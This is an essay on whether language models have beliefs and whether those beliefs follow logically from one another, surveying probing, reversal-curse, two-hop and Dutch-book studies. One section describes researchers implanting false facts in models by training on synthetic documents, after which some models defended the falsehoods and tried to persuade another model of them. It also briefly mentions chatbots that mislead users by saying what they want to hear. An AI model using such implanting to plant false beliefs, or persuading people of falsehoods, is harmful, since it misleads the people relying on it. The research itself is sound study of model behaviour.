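1. ChatGPT understands our questions and answers them. If you ask it for the capital of France, it tells you that it is Paris.
2. Anything that reliably gives correct answers to a variety of questions on a topic knows things about that topic.
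3. Anything that knows something believes it.
4. So ChatGPT has beliefs.

They argue in the same way from answers to actions, from actions to intentions, and from intentions to goals, and conclude that ChatGPT is a "full-blown" linguistic and cognitive agent. They do not start from a theory of belief or from research on the model's internal workings.

Critics will reject the first step because they think ChatGPT is just sophisticated autocomplete and only seems to understand. Cappelen and Dever answer that something can be autocomplete without being *just* autocomplete, as a van Gogh is both pigment suspended in oil and a work of art. This is a good reply, but it doesn't establish the first step. A ticket machine also gives the right answer when someone selects a destination, and few people think it understands the question. ChatGPT is a better candidate because it can also explain its answer,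 correct it and use it to plan a weekend in Paris. But then the argument depends on how well beliefs explain a wide range of behaviour, which is the interpretationist's question.

In *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman define interpretationism as the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. Smolin and Wilder quote this definition in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026). The definition turns McCarthy's test of usefulness into a test of whether the machine really has the belief.

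Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for internal states that represent the world and for stable dispositions to act. They find good evidence of the first. Their main example is an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3". They never gave it the rules or showed it a board, but it learnt to produce mostly legal moves. To find out how, the researchers trained a probe, a smaller program whose only input was the model's internal activity, to classify each square as black, white or empty. Its error rate was only 1.7%.

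If the model has beliefs about the board, they are unstated, since it outputs only moves. A probe can show that a model carries information without showing that the model uses it, so Goldstein and Levinstein also require the internal states to affect the output, and cite evidence that they do. They also acknowledge other researchers' suggestion that the Othello model picks its moves with thousands of narrow rules, which would make it more like Dennett's chess program, which tended to move its queen early although nothing in its code represented that tendency.

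### Objections to machine belief

Many objections start from how developers train the models. Inferring that a model only predicts words because it was trained only to predict words is what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, which confuses the training goal with a complete description of what the model does. Keeping track of the board is a good way to predict Othello moves, and Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that representing the world is likewise a good way to predict what people write about it.

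Li and colleagues tested another objection, that models memorise answers, by choosing one of the four possible opening moves and removing every game that began with it from the training data. The model did equally well in the games it had not seen, which memory alone cannot explain.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller object that text gives a model no contact with the things the text is about. They imagine an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages. An islander then describes a catapult she has invented. Since the octopus has never seen anything on the islands, they argue, it will not know what she is talking about. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view about the octopus, but reply that a clever enough one could form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. They add that many models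 now process images as well as text, which answers the objection for those models, but only by supplying the contact that Bender and Koller said was missing.

Another worry is that a model's weights stop changing after training, while Grace Helton has argued that nothing counts as a belief unless the believer can revise it in response to evidence. But if you tell a chatbot that a meeting has moved to Thursday, its later answers in that conversation will usually reflect this. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that the weights contain something like standing beliefs, while the activity a conversation produces is more like occurrent belief. They allow that by Helton's standard only the occurrent ones might be beliefs. That would exclude most of the commonplace beliefs a model might have, such as that moose are larger than golf balls. But the standard may exclude some human beliefs too, since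 hardly anything would persuade the driver that objects vanish when she blinks.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) denies that language models have the intentions that meaning requires. In the paper's example, Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Whether her sentence is about an animal or sports equipment depends on which she intended. Her intention need not be conscious. It is enough that her concept of the animal, rather than her concept of the equipment, led her to say "bat". The paper argues that language models lack even this kind of intention, so their outputs have no meaning, however useful people find them.

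One of their reasons is that a model represents "bat" with the same list of numbers whether the word means the animal or the cricket bat. This is true only of the first layer. In later layers, attention can give "bat" different lists after a sentence about caves and after a sentence about cricket.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's other reasons are harder to answer. They point out that the same kind of program can process proteins or brain scans, and they doubt that a model can encode that its numbers stand for words, let alone what the words mean. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen think a word's history can supply its meaning. Suppose Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats this to her teacher. She has no true beliefs about Peano, but she is talking about him, because she got the name from people who use it for him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye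 reply, following Saul Kripke, that she must also intend to use the name as they do. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not using it to talk about the emperor. It is unclear whether a language model can have even this intention.

But a system could have beliefs even if its words meant nothing. Goldstein and Levinstein compare such a system to someone who recites French sentences without knowing French. The meaning of her sentences may be open to question, but she certainly has beliefs. An interpreter could therefore treat a model's text as one more kind of behaviour to explain, as Lewis at first treated Karl's speech.

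We would not deny beliefs to a person who could act only by typing, so producing text may be enough to reveal beliefs. Some models also now do much more than converse. Coding agents, for example, break a large task into steps, write programs, test them and change their plans when something fails. If an agent reopens a file after a failed test, the natural explanation is that it believes the file contains the mistake and wants to fix it.

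Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious objection. Slightly rewording a question can greatly change a model's behaviour. An interpreter who has to attribute one belief to explain Monday's answer and the opposite belief to explain Tuesday's cannot predict Wednesday's. They suggest two replies. Each conversation may involve a separate agent with its own beliefs, or there may be one agent with a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, that does not always say what it believes. Without other evidence of what the agent believes, the second reply could excuse any inconsistency. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that whether language models have robust dispositions to act is still an open question, and they ask for more research on how stable the models' behaviour is.

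### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder tested whether beliefs help predict what language models do. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the models read a patient's medical details and considered whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, they read part of a game of Werewolf, in which villagers try to identify the werewolves among them, and considered whether a particular player was one. In the third, they read about a social science experiment and considered which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

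Each model answered 16 separate prompts about each case:

- Three asked how likely the proposition was. The model answered with a number, with a phrase from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or by choosing one of five ranges.
- One asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient.
- Four asked for the decision given a threshold, such as screening anyone whose probability of disease is at least 10%.
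- Four offered a bet on the proposition.
- Four asked for the decision given the costs of the two possible errors, for example that missing a case is nine times as bad as a needless test.

They chose the numbers so that the last three kinds of prompt matched. Suppose a bet wins r points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. Someone whose credence in the disease is p gains on average by accepting it if:

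r × p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/(r + 1)

The bet with r = 9 is worth accepting if p is above 1/10, so it corresponds to a threshold of 10%. The bet with r = 4 corresponds to a threshold of 20%. A model whose degree of belief is 0.15 should therefore accept the first bet and decline the second, and it should screen the patient at a threshold of 10% but not at 20%.

Smolin and Wilder assumed that all 16 answers to a case depended on a single number between 0 and 1, which they took to be the model's degree of belief. Each answer could reflect it imperfectly. For decisions, they firmly required only that a higher degree of belief make a "yes" more likely. They used most of the cases to estimate how strongly each kind of answer depended on the number, and set aside a fifth of the cases for testing. In the test cases, they inferred the degree of belief from the three answers about likelihood and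 used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred it from the decisions and used it to predict the answers about likelihood.

They scored the predictions by concordance, which measures how often the predictions correctly order two cases in which a model answered the same prompt differently. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect predictions 1. The most capable models had scores of roughly 0.8 to 0.95, and weaker models had much lower scores. Allowing two hidden numbers per case instead of one made no detectable difference.

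For the best models, the researchers could fit their method to two of the domains, using only two of the three matching kinds of prompt, and still predict answers to the third kind in the third domain. Using only the probability that these models gave when asked for one, the researchers got more than 90% of the predictive performance they got from using all the other answers.

Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision about a threshold. This gap had largely disappeared in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder do not conclude that the weaker models have no beliefs, since their decisions still varied with the inferred degree of belief. A person who dislikes gambling may also turn down a bet that matches her credence.

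The results are good evidence that the strongest models' answers are stable enough to predict, at least on these tasks. They are weaker evidence that the models had the beliefs before anyone asked, because the test does not distinguish having a belief from being disposed to form one. Each prompt told the model to reason before answering, so it could have worked out the probability afresh every time. Joe would pass a similar test about his 156 eggs if he redid the multiplication for each question.

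It also examines one proposition at a time. In one Werewolf game, two of the eight players are werewolves, one villager has died, and the model sees the game from the position of Alex, who knows that he is not a werewolf. Two of the other six players must then be werewolves, so the model's credences that each of them is a werewolf should add up to 2. Suppose it would give each a credence of 0.6, which adds up to 3.6. The prompts for this case are all about one player, Jamie, so the model could still answer every prompt as someone with a credence of 0.6 should. Because the model could score highly even if its beliefs did not fit together, we can't infer from a high score whether it believes what follows from its beliefs.

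### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for beliefs in the calculations that produce a model's answers. David Chalmers calls this propositional interpretability, because it aims to explain what happens inside an AI system in terms of attitudes to propositions, such as believing or wanting something to be true. In a 2025 paper, he proposed the goal of "thought logging", which means recording a system's attitudes as they change. Since tacit beliefs are unlimited in number, such a log would need a way to generate them from a shorter list.

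To recognise a belief inside a model, we need to know what would count as one. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four standards in 2024, which Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, summarise roughly as follows:

- Accuracy: the state represents things correctly where we would expect the system to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it fits with the system's other states of the same kind, which should be consistent or nearly so.
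- Uniformity: it works in the same way across different subjects.
- Use: it helps to produce what the system does.

Coherence comes closest to closure, but it is less demanding. A model could meet it without believing every remote consequence of its beliefs.

Much of the research uses probes like the one in the Othello experiment. Researchers give a model sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" and "Russia is smaller than Hungary", and train a probe to tell from the model's internal activity which are true. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported success with such a probe, but Levinstein and Herrmann showed that it failed when the sentences contained negations, so it had not detected truth in general. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark later argued that large enough models have a more general representation of truth, and found that altering it could change whether a model treated a statement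 as true. According to Friedman and Duede, there is still no consensus about whether models have beliefs.

Friedman and Duede doubt that probes could settle the question. A probe trained to detect true sentences may have learnt to detect sentences that most experts believe, because these are mostly the same sentences. It is also hard to distinguish belief from acceptance with a probe. The chess players who treated a black queen as white let this guide their moves without believing it, and a state in a model could play the same role. Friedman and Duede recommend testing for the difference by changing the evidence and the practical stakes. A belief should respond to evidence and stay much the same when only the stakes change, whereas acceptance depends on what is at stake.

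Smolin and Wilder varied the stakes by changing the bets and the costs of error. A single degree of belief predicted the strongest models' decisions throughout, which is some evidence that these models were not just accepting whatever suited the occasion. Such a test has to allow for the effect of the stakes on what people do. Iris, for example, would have left her umbrella at home if she had been wearing wellingtons.

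Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers should first study how models behave in varied conversations and with different tools, and then look inside the models for what produces that behaviour. They borrow a comparison from neuroscience, in which someone who studied only an ostrich feather would never discover that birds fly. They still see some value in internal research, and it may work better than studying behaviour for at least one purpose. If a chatbot tells users what they want to hear, its answers are poor evidence of what it believes. A stable internal state that tracked the truth while the answers varied would support the suggestion that the chatbot was misleading people.

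For a representationalist, such a state is also what a belief consists in. Goldstein and Levinstein think the question will be easier to settle on this view than on an interpretationist one, because researchers can examine everything inside a language model, which they cannot do with a brain. But under the standard of use, researchers must know what a state does in many situations before they call it a belief. Representationalists therefore need evidence about behaviour as well, while an interpretationist who can already predict a model well enough does not need to look inside it.

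### Whose beliefs are they?

When a chatbot gives an answer, we might attribute the belief it expresses to any of several things. One is the model, which has the same weights in every conversation. Another is an instance, which is the model together with the text of a single conversation. A third is a character the model plays, such as a medieval farmer in a story.

Smolin and Wilder compared the model with its instances. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about 30 cases from each domain, five separate times per case, without stating a probability. They then continued each piece of reasoning five separate times, each time asking for a probability, which produced 750 answers per model and domain. Typically, about half of the variation between answers to the same case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. They also used answers that followed one piece of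 reasoning to predict answers that followed another. These predictions were better than guessing, but predictions from answers that followed the same piece of reasoning were usually better.

An interpretationist can attribute a belief either to the model or to the instance in a single conversation, depending on whose behavior the belief helps to predict. If the belief that moose are larger than golf balls helps to predict responses in nearly every conversation, it is reasonable to attribute it to the model. If a user mentions in one conversation that her spare key is under the red pot, only the instance in that conversation should count as believing it.

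The intentional stance is harder to apply when a chatbot plays a character. While it plays the farmer, we can best predict its answers by supposing that it believes the sun goes round the earth, but this will probably fail if the user interrupts the story to ask for help with her astronomy homework. We would say that an actor had only been pretending, because we know what he believes offstage. It is less clear that a chatbot is ever out of character. Murray Shanahan and colleagues have suggested that we think of chatbots as playing roles, and the helpful assistant that answers the homework question may be one more role, learnt in post-training.

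The choice of believer also affects what counts as a failure of closure. Suppose a chatbot accepts in one conversation that Nassau Street runs east-west and in another that the railway is parallel to it. If the believer is the model, we could say that it has failed to put two of its beliefs together, as Lewis once did. But Lewis could correct his mistake as soon as he thought about both beliefs at once. If the conversations share no memory, the chatbot can't consider both premises together unless a user copies one into the other conversation. It then seems better to say that there are two believers, and that neither has failed to draw a conclusion from its own beliefs.

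## Do language models believe what follows from their beliefs?

To test whether a language model believes what follows from its beliefs, supposing that it has any, researchers give it a new fact, usually an invented one, and ask about consequences that nobody has told it. They use new facts because a model's answers about familiar ones are poor evidence about closure. If a chatbot answers that a moose is larger than a golf ball, it may have combined what it learnt about moose and about golf balls, or its training text may have contained a similar comparison.

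Researchers can give a model a new fact by writing it into a conversation or by training the model on it. Training is the better test of what the model itself believes, because the fact then has to come from the model's weights and can affect every later conversation.

### From "A is B" to "B is A"

In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often could not answer questions that required "B is A". They called this the reversal curse. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) gives the example of a model that learns to answer "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" with "Mary Lee Pfeiffer", but cannot answer "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?"

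*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" does not always follow from "A is B". For example, moose are animals, but not all animals are moose. A fair test needs a relation and its true inverse, as in "A is a parent of B" and "B is a child of A". These sentences entail each other, so a model that believes one without the other violates closure under equivalence. The inference is about as easy as the one from "the moose is larger than the golf ball" to "the golf ball is smaller than the moose".

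The cause seems to be word order. Since a model predicts text from left to right, a sentence that starts with Cruise and ends with Pfeiffer doesn't train it to get from Pfeiffer to Cruise. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) supports this with controlled experiments. The models understood inverse relations well enough, and training them on facts in both orders made them almost equally accurate in both directions.

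People have a milder version of the same problem. Jack could not recall who lived in apartment 23-H, but we still say he believes Beatrice Ogden lives there, partly because he would agree at once if someone suggested her name. A model might also do better if asked "Is Tom Cruise Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?", since it could then start from Cruise.

Other early work changed a fact that a model had already learnt and looked for ripple effects. If someone edits a model so that it gives Rome as the capital of France, it should also give the Tiber as the river through the French capital. Roi Cohen and colleagues tested edits for such consequences in 2023 and found that the editing methods of the time often failed to produce them. In 2024, Afra Feyza Akyürek and colleagues tried to fix this by training models on consequences that the models had inferred themselves. This may make a model more consistent,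 but partly because the model has now been trained on conclusions that it could already have derived.

### Putting two facts together

Most of the interesting consequences of a belief depend on more than one premise. Researchers test whether models draw these consequences by asking two-hop questions, which require a model to recall one fact and use it to look up another. An example from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon.

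If a model writes out the steps, "Tesla died at 86" becomes part of the text it continues. If it has to answer at once, it must make the whole inference in the computation that produces the answer. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), Ofir Press and colleagues showed in 2023 that models often fail two-hop questions even when they know both facts. Later studies found that a model may work out the intermediate item, here the number 86, without its later layers using it.

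*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) ran a cleaner test by training models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts, so that they could not have seen the answers before. Suppose a model is taught that Tim's wife is Rosa and that Rosa was born in Lisbon. If it is allowed to write out its reasoning, it will probably be able to say where Tim's wife was born, but if it has to answer at once, it fails. It can succeed without written steps when only one of the facts is invented, for example if it is asked which country Rosa was born in and already knows that Lisbon is in Portugal.

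This is awkward for accounts that measure an inference's difficulty by its number of steps, because both questions take the same number. Perhaps the model can infer Portugal from Lisbon because it has seen "Lisbon" in thousands of contexts, including many that required that inference, but has seen only a few sentences about Rosa.

An experiment in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) fits this suggestion. Zhang and Chen trained several kinds of model on artificial text they had constructed. A standard transformer, the design behind most language models, answered almost no two-hop questions unless the intermediate item had appeared in some two-hop example during training. They then designed models that pass the intermediate item to a second round of calculation as a token, much as if they had written it down. Two of the three versions answered the questions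 almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answers. When trained to predict every token, as language models normally are, the new models improved and then got worse, although they could still recall both facts.

Models do better with facts they learned in pretraining. In a test by Redwood Research, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions without writing anything first. Claude Opus 4, an older model, answered 31% and 7%. Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5, so newer models are not always better at this. Google and Anthropic have released several models since, so these figures may be out of date.

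### Twenty-four false facts

Someone who believes something does more than answer questions about it. She also relies on it in tasks where nobody mentions it, and does not drop it as soon as somebody objects. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested for all of this by implanting 24 false facts in language models, mainly Llama 3.3 70B and usually one fact at a time. The facts came in four grades of plausibility:

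| Grade | Example |
|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |
| Earlier events | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022 |
| Subtle errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious errors | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |

For each fact, the researchers used a description, several paragraphs long, of a world where it was true. They compared three ways of getting the model to believe it:

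- Prompting: another model wrote 20 sets of instructions that were meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the most effective one.
- Direct editing: they split the description into single-sentence claims and altered the weights that connected the subject of each claim with its object.
- Training on synthetic documents: a model wrote 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents that supported the fact. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama on them.

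One of the false facts was that cakes should bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To see how widely the model applied this belief, Slocum and colleagues asked it to write code for a smart oven. They also asked it about heat safety rules in commercial bakeries and for a rough estimate of what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance. That spending depends on how long ovens last, and therefore on how hot they run. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and skipped unclear answers.

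Prompting and training on documents both did well on these tests, except with some egregious facts. Direct editing did badly. It often implanted one consequence of a fact without the others, as in the earlier work on ripple effects.

The researchers then challenged the models by telling them that they had just learnt something false and should answer from first principles, asking them to find the mistakes in a text that agreed with the false fact, and having another model argue with them for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the false fact. Models trained on the documents mostly did not, and some tried to persuade the other model of it, although they were again more likely to abandon the egregious facts.

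Extra reasoning made almost no difference. The researchers gave Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, up to about 1,200 tokens to check its beliefs for contradictions, but it changed sides partway through in 10% of cases or fewer. In one case it wrote that 350°F was common advice but still answered 450°F.

The prompted models resemble the chess players who agreed to treat a black queen as white. The models used the false fact in their plans but dropped it when questioned, which looks more like acceptance than belief. Training could produce something similar. Models trained on conversations with an instruction to pretend that the fact was true went back to the truth when the instruction was removed. But labelling each document as false had little effect except on the egregious facts.

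It is less clear whether the models worked out the consequences themselves. The description of each imaginary world included some implications of the false fact, and the documents based on it probably spelled out many more, so a model that recommends thicker oven gloves may have read about them there. When the researchers replaced the varied documents with the same number of paraphrases of the description, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on indirect ones. Slocum and colleagues think that varied documents force a model to integrate a fact with the rest of what it knows, but such documents may also just state more of the fact's consequences.

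This explanation is incomplete, because the documents were all in English, but the models gave the same false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. So a model can carry a new belief from one language to another, although it may answer "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" correctly and still fail to answer "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?"

The researchers also trained probes on the models' internal activations, using ordinary true and false statements, and then applied them to the implanted facts. The probes mostly classified the false facts as true and the original facts as false, for both prompting and documents. These probes therefore did not detect the difference between the two methods that questioning had revealed.

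A stricter test used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 20 false facts and 20 true ones implanted together. The researchers trained probes specifically to tell the false facts from true statements, holding out one topic at a time for testing. The probes picked out most of the false facts, but missed those about recent events and three of the five about earlier events. Detecting a false fact this way doesn't show that the model disbelieves it, because training may have marked it in some other way. For example, the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise.

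### The inverse-cube law

Doubling your distance from a planet reduces its gravitational pull to a quarter (1/2²) under Newton's law, but would reduce it to an eighth (1/2³) under an inverse-cube law. A model trained on documents about the inverse-cube law used it to solve physics problems. But when Slocum and colleagues showed the model a text that stated the inverse-cube law and asked what was false in it, the model could identify the law as false.

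Possible-worlds theories cannot describe this model with one set of worlds, because there is no world where the inverse-cube law is both true and false. Lewis could put the two beliefs in separate fragments, and Elga and Rayo's access tables would also show which belief guides each task. An engineer needs that information before letting the model plan a satellite's orbit.

The models with more plausible false facts were also asked to find a mistake and typically missed it, so the hint that the text contained one probably doesn't explain the result. It is harder to rule out that the model never believed the inverse-cube law and only accepted it to solve problems, as a student might in an exercise about an imaginary universe, since models were also most likely to abandon the egregious facts under pressure. One test would be to ask the model to solve a problem and then mark its own solution.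 If its beliefs were divided into two fragments, it might then correct itself, as Lewis did.

The example also shows why it is hard to say what a model ought to conclude from a new fact. If gravity followed an inverse-cube law, a planet that strayed slightly from a circular orbit would spiral into the sun or drift away. Someone who came to believe in this law would have to give up either the belief that the earth has orbited the sun for billions of years or some of the physics that connects the two. The researchers wrote long descriptions partly to settle such questions. Without one, a model that kept its old beliefs about the earth's orbit might have missed a consequence or assumed that something else held the planets in place.

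### Irrelevant remarks and losing bets

The gravity model changed its answer when the task changed, but adding an irrelevant sentence can also change a model's answer. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, added such sentences to the beginning of questions. One question was how many more people visited Buckingham Palace on a day with 317 visitors than on the previous day, which had 295. The answer is 22, with or without the opening sentence "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend."

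They collected 30 answers to each question with such additions and 30 without, and scored how similar the two sets were. They did this for 16 models on six sets of questions, and for ten more models on one of the sets. Steadier answers were more often correct. On the arithmetic problems, a randomly chosen correct answer scored as steadier than a randomly chosen wrong one about 92% of the time, compared with 86% for repeating the same question and checking whether the answers agreed. On high school statistics, the score achieved only 60%, where guessing would achieve 50%.

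This tests whether a belief is stable, not whether it is closed under entailment. Some stable answers were also wrong. But if a model changes its answer to a subtraction problem because of a remark about tourists, it hardly has a belief about the answer that could entail anything else.

Bets test closure more directly. If p entails q, nobody should be more confident of p than of q. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.4 that there is a moose ahead and only 0.3 that there is an animal ahead, and treats these as fair prices for tickets that pay 1 if the claim is true. A bookmaker could sell it the moose ticket for 0.4 and buy the animal ticket from it for 0.3, which leaves him 0.1 ahead. If there is a moose, both tickets pay and the payments cancel out. If there is some other animal, only the bookmaker's ticket pays. If there is no animal, neither pays. The bookmaker gains at least 0.1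 in every case. A set of bets that guarantees a loss for one side is called a Dutch book.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) sets out a test of this kind with six events, each of which includes the one before, so a model's probabilities should never fall from one event to the next. A second test checks whether a model gives the same probability to one event described in two ways, which is closure under equivalence applied to credences.

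Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to predict share prices. In one especially bad case, a model gave these probabilities for the next day's return, measured in standard deviations:

- between −1 and 0: 0.4000
- between 0 and 1: 0.3833
- between −1 and 1: 0.8167.

The first two should add up to the third, 0.8167, but they add up to 0.7833. At these prices, someone who bought a third of a ticket on each of the first two and sold a third of a ticket on the last would be certain to gain (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3 ≈ 0.011.

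Across 100 combinations of a stock and a date, the average guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. This profit also measures how far the answers were from being coherent. Making a typical set coherent would require changing at least one probability by about 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and 20 percentage points for Mistral Small 3.2. More coherent models also tended to make more accurate predictions.

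Andrews and Sarkar asked the model each question in a separate conversation. When they instead asked GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions about a share together, the profit almost disappeared. Random variation does not explain the difference, since 95% of its answers were the same every time they repeated a question. Irrelevant remarks such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" made the model less coherent, as did questions that linked two shares or two days.

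If each conversation has its own believer, no believer gave more than one probability, so none was incoherent. But the answers were so stable across conversations that it seems reasonable to attribute them to the model. On that view, the model resembles Lewis, whose beliefs became consistent when he considered them together.

Nobody could check every possible set of bets, because no known method can, in general, quickly decide whether a large set of probabilities is coherent. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, therefore considers a trader who can combine only a few related claims, such as a claim and its negation, or two premises and a conclusion. This is loosely similar to limiting how many reasoning steps an agent can take.

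The paper has not been peer reviewed, and its results are mixed. In four small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, the median profit within one question format was at most 0.024, below the threshold of 0.05 that Dragonevskiy had set in advance for abandoning the project. Dragonevskiy found larger profits from betting on the same claim in two formats, a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English. These averaged 0.15 for the smallest model and 0.064 for the largest. Dragonevskiy made this comparison only after the main measure had come out near zero, so the result needs confirming.

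A model can also be coherent without being informative. If it gives a probability of 0.5 to every claim and its negation, bets on such pairs can't guarantee it a loss, but its probabilities don't indicate which claims are true. The largest model in the study, by contrast, was almost completely certain of most of its answers, whether or not it had grounds for them.

The paper also suggests why a model's credences might depend on how someone asks. Suppose half of a model's training text comes from a writer who says that moose can dive and half from one who denies it. The first writes formally 80% of the time and the second 20%. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give a probability of 0.8 that a formal passage says moose can dive, and 0.2 that an informal one does. These are correct predictions about the writers, but they look inconsistent if we take them to be the model's credences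 about moose.

### Did the model believe it before it reasoned?

Fragmentation seems to fit the gravity case and the bets better than the other accounts of human belief do, and it may be easier to defend for models than for people. Norby objected that we can identify a person's fragments only from the behaviour they are supposed to explain. With a model, researchers can also examine the training text. If they found that formal and informal passages contained conflicting claims about moose, they could predict, before asking the model anything, that its answers would vary with the style of the question.

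Fragmentation is less helpful with two-hop questions. The model that cannot say where Tim's wife was born can recall each fact when asked about it separately, and the question seems to call for both. A more informative explanation is that the model has only a fixed number of layers in which to reason before it produces each token, much as the driver had only half a second. Saying that recalling Rosa's birthplace after reading "Rosa" and recalling it after reading "Tim's wife" are different tasks comes close to restating that the model cannot answer.

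Now suppose the model writes "Tim's wife is Rosa, and Rosa was born in Lisbon" and then correctly answers "Lisbon". It probably did not believe beforehand that Tim's wife was born in Lisbon. Like Joe before he multiplied thirteen by twelve, it had the premises and a reliable way of reaching the conclusion, but could not yet use the conclusion. Writing "Rosa" reported a belief and also put her name where the next steps of the calculation could use it. In Bjerring and Skipper's terms, the conclusion was within reach after some steps of reasoning.

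A representationalist might answer that the conclusion counts as a tacit belief because deriving it takes only two short sentences. But as the case of 112 suggested, being able to derive something quickly does not seem to be enough to show that one already believes it. The model also fails when it has to answer at once, which is further evidence that it did not already believe the conclusion.

A correct answer without written steps is harder to interpret. When Gemini 3 Pro answers "radon" immediately, it may have already stored some connection between Tesla's age and the element, or it may have combined the two facts when asked. Better evidence of prior belief would be the conclusion affecting the model's work on a task where nobody asked for it, as the temperature for cakes affected the code for the oven.

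In practice, the difference often will not matter. If a coding agent always writes out its reasoning before it acts, an engineer can often predict its actions from conclusions it has not yet drawn, just as we can predict that a man who sees heavy snow will put on his winter jacket. The prediction is less reliable if the same model has to answer immediately, or if the conclusion conflicts with something else it believes. A person who reaches an absurd conclusion may reject a premise, but Qwen seldom rejected the false facts it had learnt, even when the researchers asked it to look for contradictions.
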